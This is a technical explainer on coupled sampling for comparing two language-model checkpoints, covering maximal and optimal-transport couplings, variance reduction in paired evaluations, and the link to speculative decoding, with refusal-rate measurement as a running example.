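# Coupled sampling for comparing two language models: maximal, optimal-transport and shared-noise couplings of next-token distributions

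## Background: random generation, paired comparison and couplings

Coupled sampling compares two language models by running both on the same prompts with their random choices linked. Language models usually pick words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, and a comparison of two models mixes this chance variation with any real difference between them. Linking the random choices leaves each model behaving as it would alone, but it can make the two models' outputs match more often, which reduces the noise and makes a real difference easier to see. A typical use is comparing two checkpoints (saved versions of one model's weights), for example from before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. The idea is older than language models. Probability theorists call a joint construction of two random objects a coupling,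 and *The random geometry of equilibrium phases*, a survey of statistical mechanics by Georgii, Häggström and Maes, describes it as a way to compare two random processes outcome by outcome.

### How a language model generates text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the network computes one number for each token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into the next-token distribution:

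p(i) = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

Here τ is the temperature, a positive number that the user chooses. The program draws one token at random from p, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The loop ends when the draw yields a special end-of-sequence token or when the output reaches a maximum length. The probability of a complete output is then a product of next-token probabilities, as Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, set out:

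P(y₁, …, yₙ) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Krishnamurthy works through one step with a three-word vocabulary. After "The dog chased", the words "cat", "ball" and "car" have logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, which at temperature 1 become probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. Halving the temperature sharpens these to about 0.86, 0.12 and 0.02, and doubling it flattens them to about 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. Krishnamurthy's figures for those two temperatures, such as 0.90 for "cat" at 0.5, contain arithmetic errors. As the temperature approaches 0, all the probability moves to the token with the highest logit. At very high temperatures, all tokens become nearly equally likely.

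A computer draws at random using a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure that expands a starting value, the seed, into a long stream of random-looking numbers. The sampler converts these numbers into tokens, for instance by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into segments as long as the tokens' probabilities and choosing the token whose segment contains the next number. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) isolates the effect of these random numbers without using a language model. Two samplers draw from the fixed distribution (0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40) with the same seed, and they return the same tokens as long as they use the same number of random numbers in the same order. Fixing the seed therefore selects one of the many outputs a model could have produced, and changing the seed usually selects another.

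The match can fail even when the seeds are identical. According to PyTorch's documentation page *Reproducibility* (2018), results may still differ across hardware or software releases. Hosted models also give varying outputs at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to the number of requests a server processes together, which affects the order in which it adds numbers and therefore the rounding errors.

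### The difference to estimate

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model and wants to know whether the new checkpoint refuses harmful requests more often than the old one. Each output gets a score of 1 if it is a refusal and 0 if it is not. Write a(x, u) for the score of checkpoint A's output on prompt x when the sampler uses the random numbers u, and b(x, u) for the score of checkpoint B's. The quantity to estimate is

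D = E a(x, u) − E b(x, u)

where E is the average over prompts and over random numbers. In practice the developer has a finite set of prompts and a few runs of each, and takes the difference of the two observed averages.

Two kinds of chance variation make that estimate less precise. Sampling noise comes from re-running the same prompt, and prompt noise comes from the choice of prompts. Wang (2025) measured both in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calling them prediction noise and data noise, across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. When both models answered the same questions, sampling noise was typically larger.

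Sampling noise can be large when measuring refusals. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and had another language model label each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs. At temperature 1.0, labels differed across the five seeds on 12.6% of prompts for Gemma 3 12B, the most consistent model, and 23.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, the least consistent. Sampling noise does not explain all of this variation, because 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts also changed label at temperature 0, which Larsen attributes to numerical variation in the hardware and inconsistent labelling. Still, the overall refusal rates of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were 79.3% and 81.3%, a two-point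 gap that is small compared with the share of prompts on which a new seed can change the label.

The instability is concentrated in a few kinds of request. Larsen counted a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By that measure, 89.3% of 112 copyright-related requests were unstable, compared with none of 15 prompts about self-harm. Linked sampling can only help on prompts like the copyright requests, because a prompt that both checkpoints always refuse adds no sampling noise.

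The usual first step to reduce noise is to give both models the same prompts. Wang likens using different prompts to comparing two students who sat exams in different years, where a ten-point lead might mean only that one exam was easier. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the standard error of a typical difference at about 6 percentage points for an unpaired comparison and 4 for a paired one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also recommends working with question-by-question differences. Miller splits each score into the model's average on that question and a random remainder, and treats the two models' remainders as uncorrelated, which is correct when each model runs with its own random numbers. Coupled generation pairs the random numbers as well as the prompts, so the remainders can be positively correlated.

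Lowering the temperature would also make outputs less variable, but it can change the quantity being measured. Miller gives the example of a true/false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 is uniformly distributed between 1/3 and 1 across questions, so its average score is 2/3. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer. It therefore gets every question right where its chance was above 1/2 and the rest wrong, which raises the average to 3/4.

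Of the remedies that Wang reviews, only averaging over repeated runs and fixing the seed preserve the mean. Wang also calls a fixed seed brittle, arguing that it works only on the exact same model. Much of the case for coupled generation depends on how serious this objection is, because two checkpoints are never the exact same model. The practical question is how quickly the benefit fades as the checkpoints become less similar.

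### What a coupling is

Let P and Q be the two checkpoints' distributions, either over the next token or over complete outputs. A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution π over pairs (i, j) whose marginals are P and Q:

Σⱼ π(i, j) = P(i) for every i, and Σᵢ π(i, j) = Q(j) for every j

Taken alone, the first members of the pairs are ordinary samples from P, and the second members are ordinary samples from Q.

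Take a position in the text at which only three tokens are possible. Checkpoint A gives them the probabilities A = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and checkpoint B gives them B = (0.6, 0.25, 0.15), with each letter standing for both the checkpoint and its distribution. Independent sampling is itself a coupling, with π(i, j) = A(i) × B(j):

| | B draws token 1 | B draws token 2 | B draws token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
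| A draws token 1 | 0.300 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.5 |
| A draws token 2 | 0.180 | 0.075 | 0.045 | 0.3 |
| A draws token 3 | 0.120 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1 |

Every other coupling of A and B fills the nine inner cells with different non-negative numbers and keeps the same totals. The agreement probability, the chance that both checkpoints draw the same token, is the sum of the diagonal. Under independent draws it is 0.300 + 0.075 + 0.030 = 0.405.

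That figure is a poor guide to how alike the checkpoints are. Two identical copies of checkpoint A, sampled independently, would agree with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, which is less often than A agrees with B. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) motivates linked sampling with a similar case. An evaluator who does not know that two models are copies may need many responses to conclude that they are equally accurate, because independent runs often give different answers. If the copies share their random numbers, they always produce the same output, so their scores differ by exactly 0.

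Linking the draws does not bias the comparison. Let r(i) be the score of output i, and let X and Y be the linked outputs of the two checkpoints on one prompt. Under any coupling,

E(r(X) − r(Y)) = Σᵢ Σⱼ π(i, j) (r(i) − r(j)) = Σᵢ P(i) r(i) − Σⱼ Q(j) r(j)

The last step uses only the two marginal conditions, so the result is the same for every coupling π. Averaging it over prompts gives D. Corvelo Benz and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the linearity of expectation. They add that coupling changes only how the outputs are paired, so it cannot affect a trait such as a model's creativity.

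The derivation requires a score that depends on only one output. A judge's verdict on which of two outputs is better depends on the pair, so its average can change with the coupling. The equality also concerns averages over many random draws. Larsen found that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0 matched the label obtained from repeated sampling 90.3% of the time, and coupling that response to another model's would not raise this figure.

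### Total variation, KL divergence and the limit on agreement

How far a coupling can raise agreement depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ |P(i) − Q(i)|

TV ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For the example pair it is ½ (0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.1. Georgii and colleagues define the same distance as the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any one event. "The output is a refusal" is an event, so on any given prompt the two checkpoints' refusal rates can differ by at most the TV between their distributions over complete outputs. Equal refusal rates do not imply a small TV, however. If both checkpoints always refuse a prompt but never with the same wording, their TV on that prompt is 1.

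A second measure, the KL divergence, averages the log-ratio of the two probabilities:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i))

With natural logarithms, KL(A ‖ B) is about 0.0211 and KL(B ‖ A) is about 0.0207, so the order matters slightly here. KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite when P assigns positive probability to a token to which Q assigns zero probability. This can happen when a sampler keeps only the few most likely tokens, since two checkpoints may keep different ones. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL / 2), gives an upper bound of 0.103 on TV for the example pair, close to the true value of 0.1.

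KL is attractive because it adds up along a text. Baptista and colleagues show that the KL divergence between two distributions over complete sequences equals the sum, over positions, of the KL between the next-token distributions, averaged over beginnings drawn from P. TV has no such rule. *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that computing TV exactly is #P-hard even when every position is independent of the others, so no efficient method is known.

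What TV does supply is a ceiling on agreement. Let X come from P and Y from Q under any coupling whatever. The proof takes two lines:

Pr(X = Y = i) ≤ min(P(i), Q(i)), because X = Y = i requires both X = i and Y = i.

Pr(X = Y) ≤ Σᵢ min(P(i), Q(i)) = 1 − TV(P, Q), because min(p, q) = ½ (p + q − |p − q|).

Both lines hold whether i stands for a token or a complete output. Georgii and colleagues prove the bound using events and show that some coupling always attains it.

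For A and B, the highest possible probability of agreement is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.9. Independent draws disagree with probability 0.595, of which only 0.1 is due to the difference between the two distributions. The other 0.495 comes from drawing separately, and a better coupling can remove it.

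## How linked sampling changes the variance of an estimated difference

Removing needless disagreement between two checkpoints is useful only if it makes the estimate of D more precise. Suppose the developer draws N prompts independently from some population and runs both checkpoints k times on each, with fresh random numbers for every prompt and every run. Write uᵢⱼ for the random numbers in run j on prompt xᵢ. The estimate is the average of all the run-by-run differences:

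D̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ (a(xᵢ, uᵢⱼ) − b(xᵢ, uᵢⱼ))

Let d(x) be the true difference on prompt x, meaning the difference between the two checkpoints' expected scores across re-runs of that prompt. Let v_A(x) and v_B(x) be the variances of the two scores across re-runs, and let c(x) be the within-prompt covariance of the scores. The variance of D̂ then follows in three steps.

On one prompt, a single run's difference has mean d(x) and variance v_A(x) + v_B(x) − 2c(x). Averaging k independent runs divides that variance by k. Next, the prompt itself is random, and the law of total variance adds the variance of d(x) across prompts to the average within-prompt variance. Finally, the N prompts are independent, so averaging over them divides everything by N:

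Var(D̂) = (1/N) [ Var d(x) + (1/k) E( v_A(x) + v_B(x) − 2c(x) ) ]

Var and E on the right are over prompts. The first term is prompt noise and the second is sampling noise. Under independent generation, c(x) is 0 for every prompt. Coupling preserves each checkpoint's output distribution, so it changes only c(x).

If the two models' scores have equal variance and correlation ρ within each prompt, linking multiplies the sampling variance of the difference by 1 − ρ, so k linked runs give the same sampling variance as k / (1 − ρ) independent ones. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, derives the same rule for simulations and applies it to an economic simulator with learned tax policies. Across 22 shared seeds, outcomes with and without a universal basic income had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. In one setting, pairing narrowed the 95% interval for the effect on wealth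 inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, from [−0.097, 0.018] to [−0.052, −0.027]. The simulator has no prompts, so all of its noise was sampling noise, which pairing can reduce.

The formula requires fresh random numbers for each prompt. If every prompt in a pass through the benchmark reuses the same seed, errors on different prompts can be correlated, and their shared part does not shrink as N grows. In an experiment in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), every multiple-choice question in a pass used the same random numbers, which pushed Qwen2.5-7B's answers in that pass towards the same letters. The shares of A, B, C and D varied between passes 11.8 times as much as they did after the answers were shuffled across passes, compared with 1.03 times for independent draws. The number of correct answers did not become more variable, because gains on some questions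 cancelled losses on others. This cancellation may not happen in a refusal test, because the same opening words can signal a refusal on every prompt. Deriving a new seed from each combination of prompt and run, and sharing it only between the two checkpoints, avoids the problem.

### Which covariance counts

Corvelo Benz and colleagues give the saving from coupling in their Proposition 1. It equates the variance of the score difference under independent generation with the variance under coupled generation plus twice the covariance of the two coupled scores. For a fixed prompt this is exact. The proposition, however, lets the prompt vary along with the random numbers, and the covariance then has two parts:

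Cov(a, b) = Cov( E[a | x], E[b | x] ) + E c(x)

The first part is positive whenever the two models tend to find the same prompts easy. Independent runs on shared prompts already benefit from it, so it is no part of the saving from linked randomness. For one run on a random prompt, the correct statement is

Var(independent difference) − Var(coupled difference) = 2 E c(x)

The error in Proposition 1 shows up when half the prompts are so easy that both models always succeed, and the other half are so hard that both always fail. The difference is then 0 on every run, linked or not, so both variances are 0. But the overall covariance is 0.25, so Proposition 1, read literally, would require 0 = 0 + 0.5. The proof replaces the average product of two separately sampled scores with the product of their averages, which is valid only when the prompt is fixed.

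The correction does not affect their other results on benchmark scores. The proofs that coupling helps in two special cases compare the models prompt by prompt, and the plots of measured covariance also treat each question separately. Wang writes out the two-part decomposition in an appendix and sets the second part to zero because the runs there are independent. Coupled generation is meant to make that part positive.

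A high correlation between two checkpoints' scores across a benchmark doesn't show that linking helped, since it can arise just because some prompts are harder for both. Estimating c(x) takes at least two linked runs per prompt. Wang's estimator of sampling noise adds the two models' separate variances, so it would overstate the noise on positively linked runs. It is safer to take the difference for each linked run, average the differences within each prompt, and divide the variance of the N averages by N. That estimate includes both kinds of noise and any covariance the link produced.

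### The best case for yes-or-no scores

How large can c(x) be? Take 0/1 scores, and suppose that on one prompt the checkpoints show the behaviour with probabilities p and q. Let J be the chance that both show it in the same linked run, so that c = J − pq. The squared difference of the scores is 1 when exactly one checkpoint shows the behaviour, which has probability p + q − 2J. Therefore

Var(a − b) = p + q − 2J − (p − q)²

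For independent runs, J = pq and the variance is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Both models cannot show the behaviour together more often than either shows it at all, so J is at most the smaller of p and q. When J reaches that limit, the variance falls to |p − q| − (p − q)², which depends only on the gap between the rates.

| Rates on the prompt | Variance, independent | Variance, ideally linked | Reduction |
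|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 52% | 0.4996 | 0.0196 | 25-fold |
| 10% and 12% | 0.1956 | 0.0196 | 10-fold |
| 1% and 1.2% | 0.0218 | 0.0020 | 11-fold |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 0.002995 | 0.000999 | 3-fold |
| 0% and 2% | 0.0196 | 0.0196 | none |

If the two models had rates of 10% and 12% on each of 500 prompts, one independent run of each model per prompt would estimate the two-point difference with a standard error of 2.0 points, which is too large to distinguish the difference from zero. Ideal linking would reduce the standard error to 0.6 points.

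For rare behaviours, linking can reduce the variance by a factor of at most roughly (p + q) / |p − q|, which depends on the relative gap between the rates p and q. If fine-tuning raises the rate of a rare behaviour by a fifth, the maximum reduction is about elevenfold. If it doubles the rate, the maximum is about threefold, however rare the behaviour is. If the behaviour is entirely new, linking cannot help, because the old checkpoint has no occurrences to pair with the new ones. Even a threefold reduction leaves many runs to do. Making the standard error half the size of the difference between 0.1% and 0.2% on one prompt takes about 12,000 independent pairs of runs, or 4,000 ideally linked pairs.

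Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that shared random numbers give the lowest possible variance when a prompt has only two possible one-token answers. The proof requires that, with the random numbers held fixed, changing the model never switches the draw to a token whose relative probability has fallen. For longer outputs, a coupling with the lowest possible variance always exists in principle. One could draw a linked pair of scores, then draw each checkpoint's output from those that earn the chosen score. A language model cannot sample this way directly because the score is unknown until the text is complete, so practical methods try to make the outputs themselves match.

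### What matching outputs guarantee

Matching outputs help because they receive matching scores. Let scores lie between 0 and 1. When the two outputs are identical the difference is 0, and otherwise its square is at most 1, so

Var(a − b) ≤ E (a − b)² ≤ Pr(outputs differ)

A maximal coupling of complete outputs minimizes the right-hand side, making it equal to the TV between the checkpoints' output distributions on that prompt. In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) use such a coupling to compare checkpoints and skip judging pairs that match, since their scores would cancel. The argument fails if the same text can receive two different scores, which can happen when a language-model judge samples its verdict. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by reusing the first score for each response to a prompt.

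The bound is more informative for common behaviours than for rare ones. With rates of 10% and 12%, independent runs have a variance of 0.1956, so any link under which the outputs differ less than 19.56% of the time is certain to reduce the variance. With rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, independent runs have a variance of only 0.002995, so the bound guarantees a reduction only if the outputs differ in fewer than about 0.3% of runs. A link with 90% agreement may well reduce the variance, but the bound is then 0.1, more than thirty times the independent value.

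Linking can fail to reduce the variance even when the outputs almost always match. Suppose they match in 99.7% of runs, and the behaviour occurs only in the remaining 0.3%, never in both outputs at once. The variance is then 0.002999, very slightly worse than with no link. The matching outputs all score 0 for both checkpoints, so they contribute nothing to the difference. An evaluator interested in a rare behaviour therefore needs to know how often it occurs in both outputs at once, and the overall agreement rate gives little information about that.

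### When linking adds noise

If c(x) is negative on average, linking makes the estimate less precise than independent runs would. Sharma gives the same warning for paired seeds. High agreement does not rule this out, as a prompt with five possible outputs illustrates:

| Output | Score | Probability under A | Probability under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Refusal 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
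| Answer 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Answer 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Answer 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Each checkpoint refuses 30% of the time, so independent runs give a score difference with variance 0.42. A maximal coupling gives both checkpoints Answer 1 in 40% of runs, which is the highest possible agreement. In the other 60% the outputs must differ, but they can be paired in several ways. Pairing one checkpoint's refusal with the other's, and Answer 2 with Answer 3, makes the scores always match, so the variance is 0. Pairing each refusal with an answer raises the variance to 0.6, and drawing the remaining outputs independently gives 0.3. All three couplings are maximal, so the agreement probability alone does not determine the variance.

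The effect on the variance of the estimate depends on the average of c(x) over prompts, so linking can still help when a few prompts have negative covariance. A bad link widens the error bar but does not bias the estimate, and the wider error bar would show up in the run-by-run analysis. For very different models, Corvelo Benz and colleagues found correlations near zero, in which case coupled and independent generation perform alike.

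### How much of the noise is sampling noise

Even a perfect link leaves the prompt noise unchanged, so the possible gain depends on how large that noise is relative to the sampling noise. Wang's study measures both for independent runs. For every pair of models evaluated on the same benchmark, it computes the variance of their difference and uses the law of total variance to split it into these two parts. The main plots include only pairs with fairly close scores, because a very large gap is clear without a careful error bar. The split could be precise where repeated answers were available, as on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, where each model answered each question about 1,000 times.

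Wang's HumanEval figures, for models with about 50% accuracy, also show what averaging over runs achieves:

| Design | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, with averaging over runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, with averaging over runs | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

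Averaging over runs removes sampling noise but leaves prompt noise, so the drop from 4 points to between 1 and 2 implies that sampling noise made up roughly 75% to 94% of the variance in the ordinary paired comparison. On MATH500, the standard error due to prompts was typically less than half of that due to sampling.

Wang's example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues to fix, comes closest to the developer's problem. Two training runs started from the same checkpoint, and one appeared to do better. With one attempt per issue, a paired analysis put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each issue's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. The standard error due to prompts was about a sixth of that due to sampling, so prompt noise accounted for about 3% of the variance. However, some of the noise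 may come from changes in the model between checkpoints, and linking the token draws would not remove that part.

The balance between sampling noise and prompt noise depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, which tests predicting what short programs do, sampling noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and prompt noise at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. Wang finds that sampling noise tends to exceed prompt noise at temperatures from 0.7 to 1. All of these benchmarks score correctness, and Wang leaves open whether the pattern extends to other kinds of evaluation. It could differ considerably for refusals, given Larsen's finding that unstable prompts cluster in a few categories.

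### The largest possible gain

With one run per prompt, removing all sampling noise would divide the variance by the ratio of total variance to prompt variance. Wang's companion table, generated in February 2026, gives the standard errors needed to compute this ratio for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro (731 problems). Standard errors below are in percentage points.

| Benchmark and quantity | Total standard error | Standard error from prompts alone | Ratio of variances |
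|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, one model's score | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Verified, paired difference | 1.9 | 0.22 | 75 |
| Pro, one model's score | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Pro, paired difference | 1.5 | 0.25 | 36 |

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) appears to conflict with this result because it measured single scores rather than differences. The study ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, mostly at temperature 0.3. The same ratio, computed for each model's own score, had a median of only 1.34 and ranged from 1.05 to 1.71. On about 80% of problems, a model passed all five runs or failed all five. A single model's score varies mainly because some problems are harder than others, and re-running doesn't reduce that variation. In a paired difference, most of the shared difficulty cancels, and most of the remaining variance is sampling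 noise.

A 75-fold reduction is still out of reach for almost any pair of checkpoints. Linking cannot remove all sampling noise from yes-or-no scores, because on each prompt the ideal link leaves |d(x)| − d(x)². Adding the prompt noise gives the smallest variance that any link can achieve with one run per prompt:

(1/N) ( E |d(x)| − D² )

The figures for SWE-bench Verified limit how much ideal linking could reduce the variance. A standard error of 0.22 points over 500 problems means the true differences d(x) have a standard deviation of about 0.049. If the checkpoints are about equally good overall, the average of |d(x)| cannot exceed 0.049. Independent runs have a variance of about 0.18 per problem, so ideal linking would reduce it by a factor of at least 3.7. The factor is near 3.7 if training shifted the success rate slightly on many problems. It approaches 75 only if training switched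 one or two problems between certain failure and certain success and didn't affect the others. These limits describe a typical pair in Wang's data, and a practical coupling will reduce the variance by less than the ideal.

Wang also gives a rule of thumb for paired comparisons, that the variance of the per-problem difference is about p(1 − p), where p is the models' accuracy. For 500 problems at 50% accuracy, this gives a standard error of 2.2 points. The derivation assumes independent runs, so linked sampling, if it works, should bring the measured standard error below the value the rule predicts.

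### More prompts or more runs

Let T be the prompt variance Var d(x) and S the average sampling variance of the difference from a single pair of runs, so that Var(D̂) = (T + S/k) / N. If the only limit is a total of M pairs of runs, then N = M/k and the variance is (kT + S) / M. This is smallest at k = 1, because a pair of runs on a new prompt reduces both terms of the variance, while a repeat on an old prompt reduces only the sampling term.

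Prompts are rarely free, particularly when each needs a reliable test or a carefully written scoring guide. If a new prompt costs c_p and one run costs c_g, the best number of runs per prompt is

k* = √( (S / T) × (c_p / c_g) )

Zhou and colleagues derive this rule for single-model scores. With their S/T of about 0.28, running each problem more than once becomes worthwhile when adding a problem takes more resources than about 3.5 runs. Five runs per problem are optimal only when adding a problem takes as much as about 88 runs. They still recommend two or three runs per problem at first, because S and T cannot be estimated separately from a single run.

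In a paired comparison, c_g is the cost of running both checkpoints once, and S/T can be far larger. The SWE-bench Verified figures give an S/T of about 74, so if a new problem costs as much as one pair of runs, the best design uses about nine runs per problem. Linking reduces S, so the best design then uses more prompts and fewer runs on each. A link that removes three quarters of the sampling noise halves k*.

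Often the prompt set is fixed, and the developer can only add runs or link them. Both change S/k, so a link that divides S by four has the same effect as using four times as many independent runs. If the developer wants to draw a conclusion about only these prompts, T drops out of the formula and linking affects the whole variance. Zhang and colleagues measure precision in this sense, so their standard errors under whole-output coupling, 0.72 to 0.77 times those of independent runs, describe sampling noise alone. If the conclusion must also cover new prompts, the variance cannot fall below T/N. On SWE-bench Verified, sampling noise falls to the level of prompt noise at about 74 independent runs per problem. Far beyond that point, only more problems would make the estimate noticeably more precise.

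## Linking one token: maximal and optimal-transport couplings

Sampling noise in a comparison of two checkpoints shrinks when their scores rise and fall together across linked runs. The simplest link is between two single tokens, one drawn from each checkpoint's next-token distribution. A short algorithm makes these tokens match with the highest possible probability, 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions.

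### The maximal coupling algorithm

Let X be checkpoint A's next token and Y checkpoint B's. The program computes both next-token distributions and then takes these steps:

1. Draw X from A.
2. With probability min(1, B(X) / A(X)), set Y equal to X.
3. Otherwise, draw Y from B's excess over A, rescaled to add up to 1. The excess at token i is max(0, B(i) − A(i)).

In the earlier example, A = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and B = (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). If X is token 1, which is more likely under B than under A, Y is always token 1 too. If X is token 2, Y is also token 2 with probability 0.25 / 0.3 = 5/6. If X is token 3, Y is also token 3 with probability 0.15 / 0.2 = 3/4. The program therefore reaches step 3 with probability 0.3 × 1/6 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.1. The leftover probability is (0, 0.05, 0.05) for A and (0.1, 0, 0) for B, so step 3 always produces token 1.

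| | B draws token 1 | B draws token 2 | B draws token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A draws token 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A draws token 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A draws token 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1 |

The totals are the same as for independent draws, but the diagonal adds up to 0.9 instead of 0.405. Step 3 has to draw Y from the excess to preserve checkpoint B's distribution. If the program redrew Y from B itself, token 1 would come up with probability 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.56 instead of 0.6.

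### Why it works

X comes straight from A, so its distribution is correct. Y can equal token i in two ways. Step 2 produces i with probability

A(i) × min(1, B(i) / A(i)) = min(A(i), B(i))

Adding this up over all tokens gives 1 − TV, so the program reaches step 3 with probability TV. B's excess also adds up to TV, because it equals B(i) − min(A(i), B(i)) at each token, and these differences sum to 1 − (1 − TV). Step 3 therefore produces i with probability

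TV × max(0, B(i) − A(i)) / TV = B(i) − min(A(i), B(i))

The two probabilities add up to B(i), as required.

X and Y always match when step 2 copies the token. They never match after step 3, because the program reaches that step only when A(X) > B(X) and then draws a Y with B(Y) > A(Y). The agreement probability is therefore exactly 1 − TV. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2025), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, give a similar proof and stress that, in practice, drawing Y requires knowing both distributions. The two checkpoints therefore cannot produce a maximal coupling if they run separately.

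*Multi-Marginal Couplings for Metropolis-Hastings* (2026) describes the same coupling more symmetrically. With probability 1 − TV, the coupling draws one token from the overlap of the two distributions and gives it to both checkpoints. Otherwise, it draws each checkpoint's token independently from that checkpoint's excess. In the example, only one token has an excess under B, so the excesses can be paired in only one way. When both sides have several tokens with an excess, independent pairing is the default, but *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo with couplings* (2017) also describes a maximal coupling that pairs them by reflection.

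Step 3 is easy for single tokens because the program can list the whole vocabulary. There are too many complete outputs to list, but the algorithm still works if the program can compute an output's probability under both checkpoints. It draws candidates y from B, accepting each with probability max(0, 1 − A(y) / B(y)), until it accepts one. Each candidate is accepted with probability TV, so a search takes 1/TV draws on average. Only a fraction TV of runs need a search, so the average is one extra draw per run, however similar the checkpoints are.

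Some runs need many more attempts than the average. At a TV of 0.01, one run in a hundred needs about a hundred attempts. Zhang and colleagues, who use this method on complete outputs, cap the attempts and record a run that reaches the cap as incomplete. Dropping these runs would bias a comparison, because only runs whose outputs differ can be incomplete.

### The same step in speculative decoding

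Many language-model systems already contain code for this algorithm, because it is the core of speculative decoding, a way to generate text faster. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, 2022) and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (*Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, 2023) developed speculative decoding independently. A small, fast draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model computes its own distributions at those positions in parallel. The program then goes through the proposals from left to right, applying step 2 with the draft model as A and the target as B. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement from the target's excess and discards the later proposals.

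The finished text has exactly the same distribution as text sampled from the target model alone. Leviathan and colleagues made the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL two to three times faster, and Chen and colleagues report a speedup of 2 to 2.5 times for the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) cites documentation of the technique for two serving systems, vLLM and NVIDIA's Triton.

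The acceptance rate in speculative decoding is the average of 1 − TV over token positions, so published rates measure how much two models' next-token distributions overlap. Leviathan and colleagues estimated it on 10,000 tokens generated by each target model. At temperature 1, the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA had an overlap of 0.74 with an 8-billion-parameter version, 0.71 with a 2-billion one and 0.57 with a 100-million one. For English-to-German translation, T5-XXL had an overlap of 0.62 with a 77-million-parameter model and 0.19 with a table of word-pair frequencies. Two checkpoints separated by a short round of fine-tuning should overlap more than models of such different sizes, though the study did not measure such pairs.

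The algorithm also works with temperature and truncation. The program first adjusts each distribution as its sampler would, then applies the algorithm to the adjusted distributions. If only A's sampler keeps a token, that token has probability 0 in B's adjusted distribution, so Y never copies it.

Leviathan and colleagues also compare their rule with one based on ordinary rejection sampling, in which the program redraws from B itself after a rejection. This is valid only if step 2 copies X with the lower probability B(X) / (M × A(X)), where M is the largest value of B(i) / A(i) over all tokens i. In the example M is 1.2, so the program would copy X 83% of the time instead of 90%. If B gives even one token many times the probability that A does, M can be very large and copying very rare, even when TV is small.

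When the two tokens differ, speculative decoding discards the draft token and continues with one text. A model comparison has to keep both tokens, so the two checkpoints continue different texts from then on.

### Optimal transport

Maximal coupling treats every mismatch as equally bad. Optimal transport lets the evaluator say how bad each one is. It assigns a cost c(i, j) to the event that A draws token i and B draws token j, and finds the coupling with the lowest average cost:

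minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ π(i, j) c(i, j)

subject to Σⱼ π(i, j) = A(i), Σᵢ π(i, j) = B(j) and π(i, j) ≥ 0

The name comes from picturing A's probabilities as piles of earth and B's as holes with the same total volume, where c(i, j) is the cost of moving one unit from pile i to hole j. The problem is a linear programme because the total cost and the constraints are linear in the unknown π, and standard solvers can handle it when the number of tokens is moderate.

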